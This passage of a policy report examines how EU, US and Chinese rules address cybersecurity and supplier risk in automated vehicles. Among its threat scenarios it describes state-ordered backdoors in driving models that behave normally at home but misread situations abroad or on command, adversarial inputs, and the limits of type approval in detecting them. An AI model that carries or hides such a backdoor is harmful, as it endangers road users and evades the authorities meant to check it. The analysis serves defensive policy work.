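The regulation also requires measures in the vehicle itself to detect and prevent attacks, and to provide data for investigating them. The data requirement could be more useful to someone examining a suspicious crash than the rules on crash recorders. But it doesn't specify which data the car must keep, so a manufacturer could comply without storing a list of detected pedestrians or a hash of the model weights.

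According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the regulation's list of threats also covers manipulated sensor inputs, and a manufacturer has to show at type approval that it can deal with them. As with software updates, the authority mainly judges the manufacturer's processes and does not search each trained model for a backdoor.

In *Connected and Exposed*, Hegyi and Erdődi (2025) compared 16 standards and regulations for connected cars. They found that none covered every type of threat and that only a few were legally binding, including Regulations No. 155 and No. 156. In the United States, NHTSA's cybersecurity guidelines for manufacturers are voluntary.

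They also found that the rules treated suppliers inconsistently. Many standards place no direct duty on suppliers, so security often depends on how much influence the carmaker has over them. A large manufacturer can insist on inspecting the source code of a small firm that makes door locks, but it may have much less success with the only company that sells a suitable driving computer.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, exempts vehicles that Regulation No. 155 already covers but applies to many components sold separately, other than spare parts. Some software that a carmaker buys for its cars could therefore come under a different law from the finished car.

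### Suppliers under government pressure

For the EU assessment, experts from the member states identified 107 risks and scored each for impact and likelihood. Fourteen scored critical for impact and medium for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. These scores are expert judgments, not rates calculated from past attacks.

Three of the 14 concern the systems that perceive the road and decide how to drive. In one, an intruder reaches these systems from another part of the car. In another, an attacker uses adversarial techniques, such as misleading patterns, to change how they work. In the third, which is closest to a backdoor, a hostile state interferes with training so that the car behaves normally at home but dangerously misreads certain situations abroad or on command.

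Two further risks involve a state forcing a company on its territory to hide malicious hardware, software or settings in its products. One concerns carmakers and the other major suppliers, such as makers of sensors or control units.

The NIS Cooperation Group thinks type approval addresses many of the 14 risks if manufacturers and authorities apply it properly. It does not think the rules deal adequately with suppliers under pressure. Type approval was designed mainly for traffic safety, and it relies on the manufacturer to keep attackers out. The manufacturer also verifies the contents of its own updates, so a company forced to weaken its pedestrian detector would verify the malicious update itself.

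The assessment has real examples of remote control by manufacturers, though none involved driving software. In 2022 a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine. In 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses or make them unusable. Many carmakers openly offer to immobilise stolen cars. Tesla's remote removal of Full Self-Driving is similar, since it changed which driver assistance an owner could use.

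Stopping a vehicle is much simpler than making it less careful around people. These examples show that manufacturers have the access, but not that anyone has prepared a harmful change to a driving model. The officials call abuse by a manufacturer unlikely, because it would ruin the company's reputation and expose it to legal action. They worry that those deterrents would fail if a government ordered it.

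On February 13, 2026, the European Commission published an assessment together with its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which sets out a common approach to judging suppliers. The assessment recommends that the Commission and member states reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for systems that make driving decisions or accept remote updates. It also suggests using several suppliers, and national rules that would allow a government to exclude one. The assessment is not binding.

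Buying from several suppliers would help most if a car's main driving software and its safety monitor came from companies in different countries. A state would then have to pressure both companies. Using two suppliers for different versions of the same detector would only limit how many cars either supplier could affect.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has gone further by banning some suppliers based on their country. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 covers passenger-car software for outside connections and for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars containing such software if it comes from firms with a sufficient link to China or Russia. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States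 from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

The rule does not cover Level 2 driver assistance, the kind most drivers use, unless the software also handles outside connections. It also does not address an employee in California who changes a detection threshold, or an intruder who steals an American company's signing key.

When the department proposed the rule in 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, said that little of the connected-car technology in the country came from China, but that some companies might need more time to change suppliers. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of defining national security too broadly and discriminating against Chinese firms.

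To comply, a carmaker has to know who wrote each piece of its software. Automotive IQ's *Automotive SBOM Explained* describes one tool for this, the software bill of materials, which lists a system's components. The list also helps a company find every car that contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. The list is less informative about a trained model. It can include the firm that supplied the weights, but a backdoor could come from one batch of recordings that the firm bought and never mentioned.

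In 2024, China issued three mandatory technical standards, covering vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495), software updates (GB 44496) and data recording for automated driving (GB 44497). They began to apply to new vehicle types on January 1, 2026. The first two address much the same topics as UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156, but the cybersecurity standard also sets specific technical requirements and describes how to test them on a vehicle.

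Such tests can show that a car rejects a forged update or a command from an unauthorised sender. They are probably more effective than another review of a company's paperwork for the elementary faults that the Tianjin contestants kept finding. They offer little protection against a weakness in software that the manufacturer itself has signed, and the authority that would have to look for such a weakness may answer to the government that ordered the manufacturer to include it.
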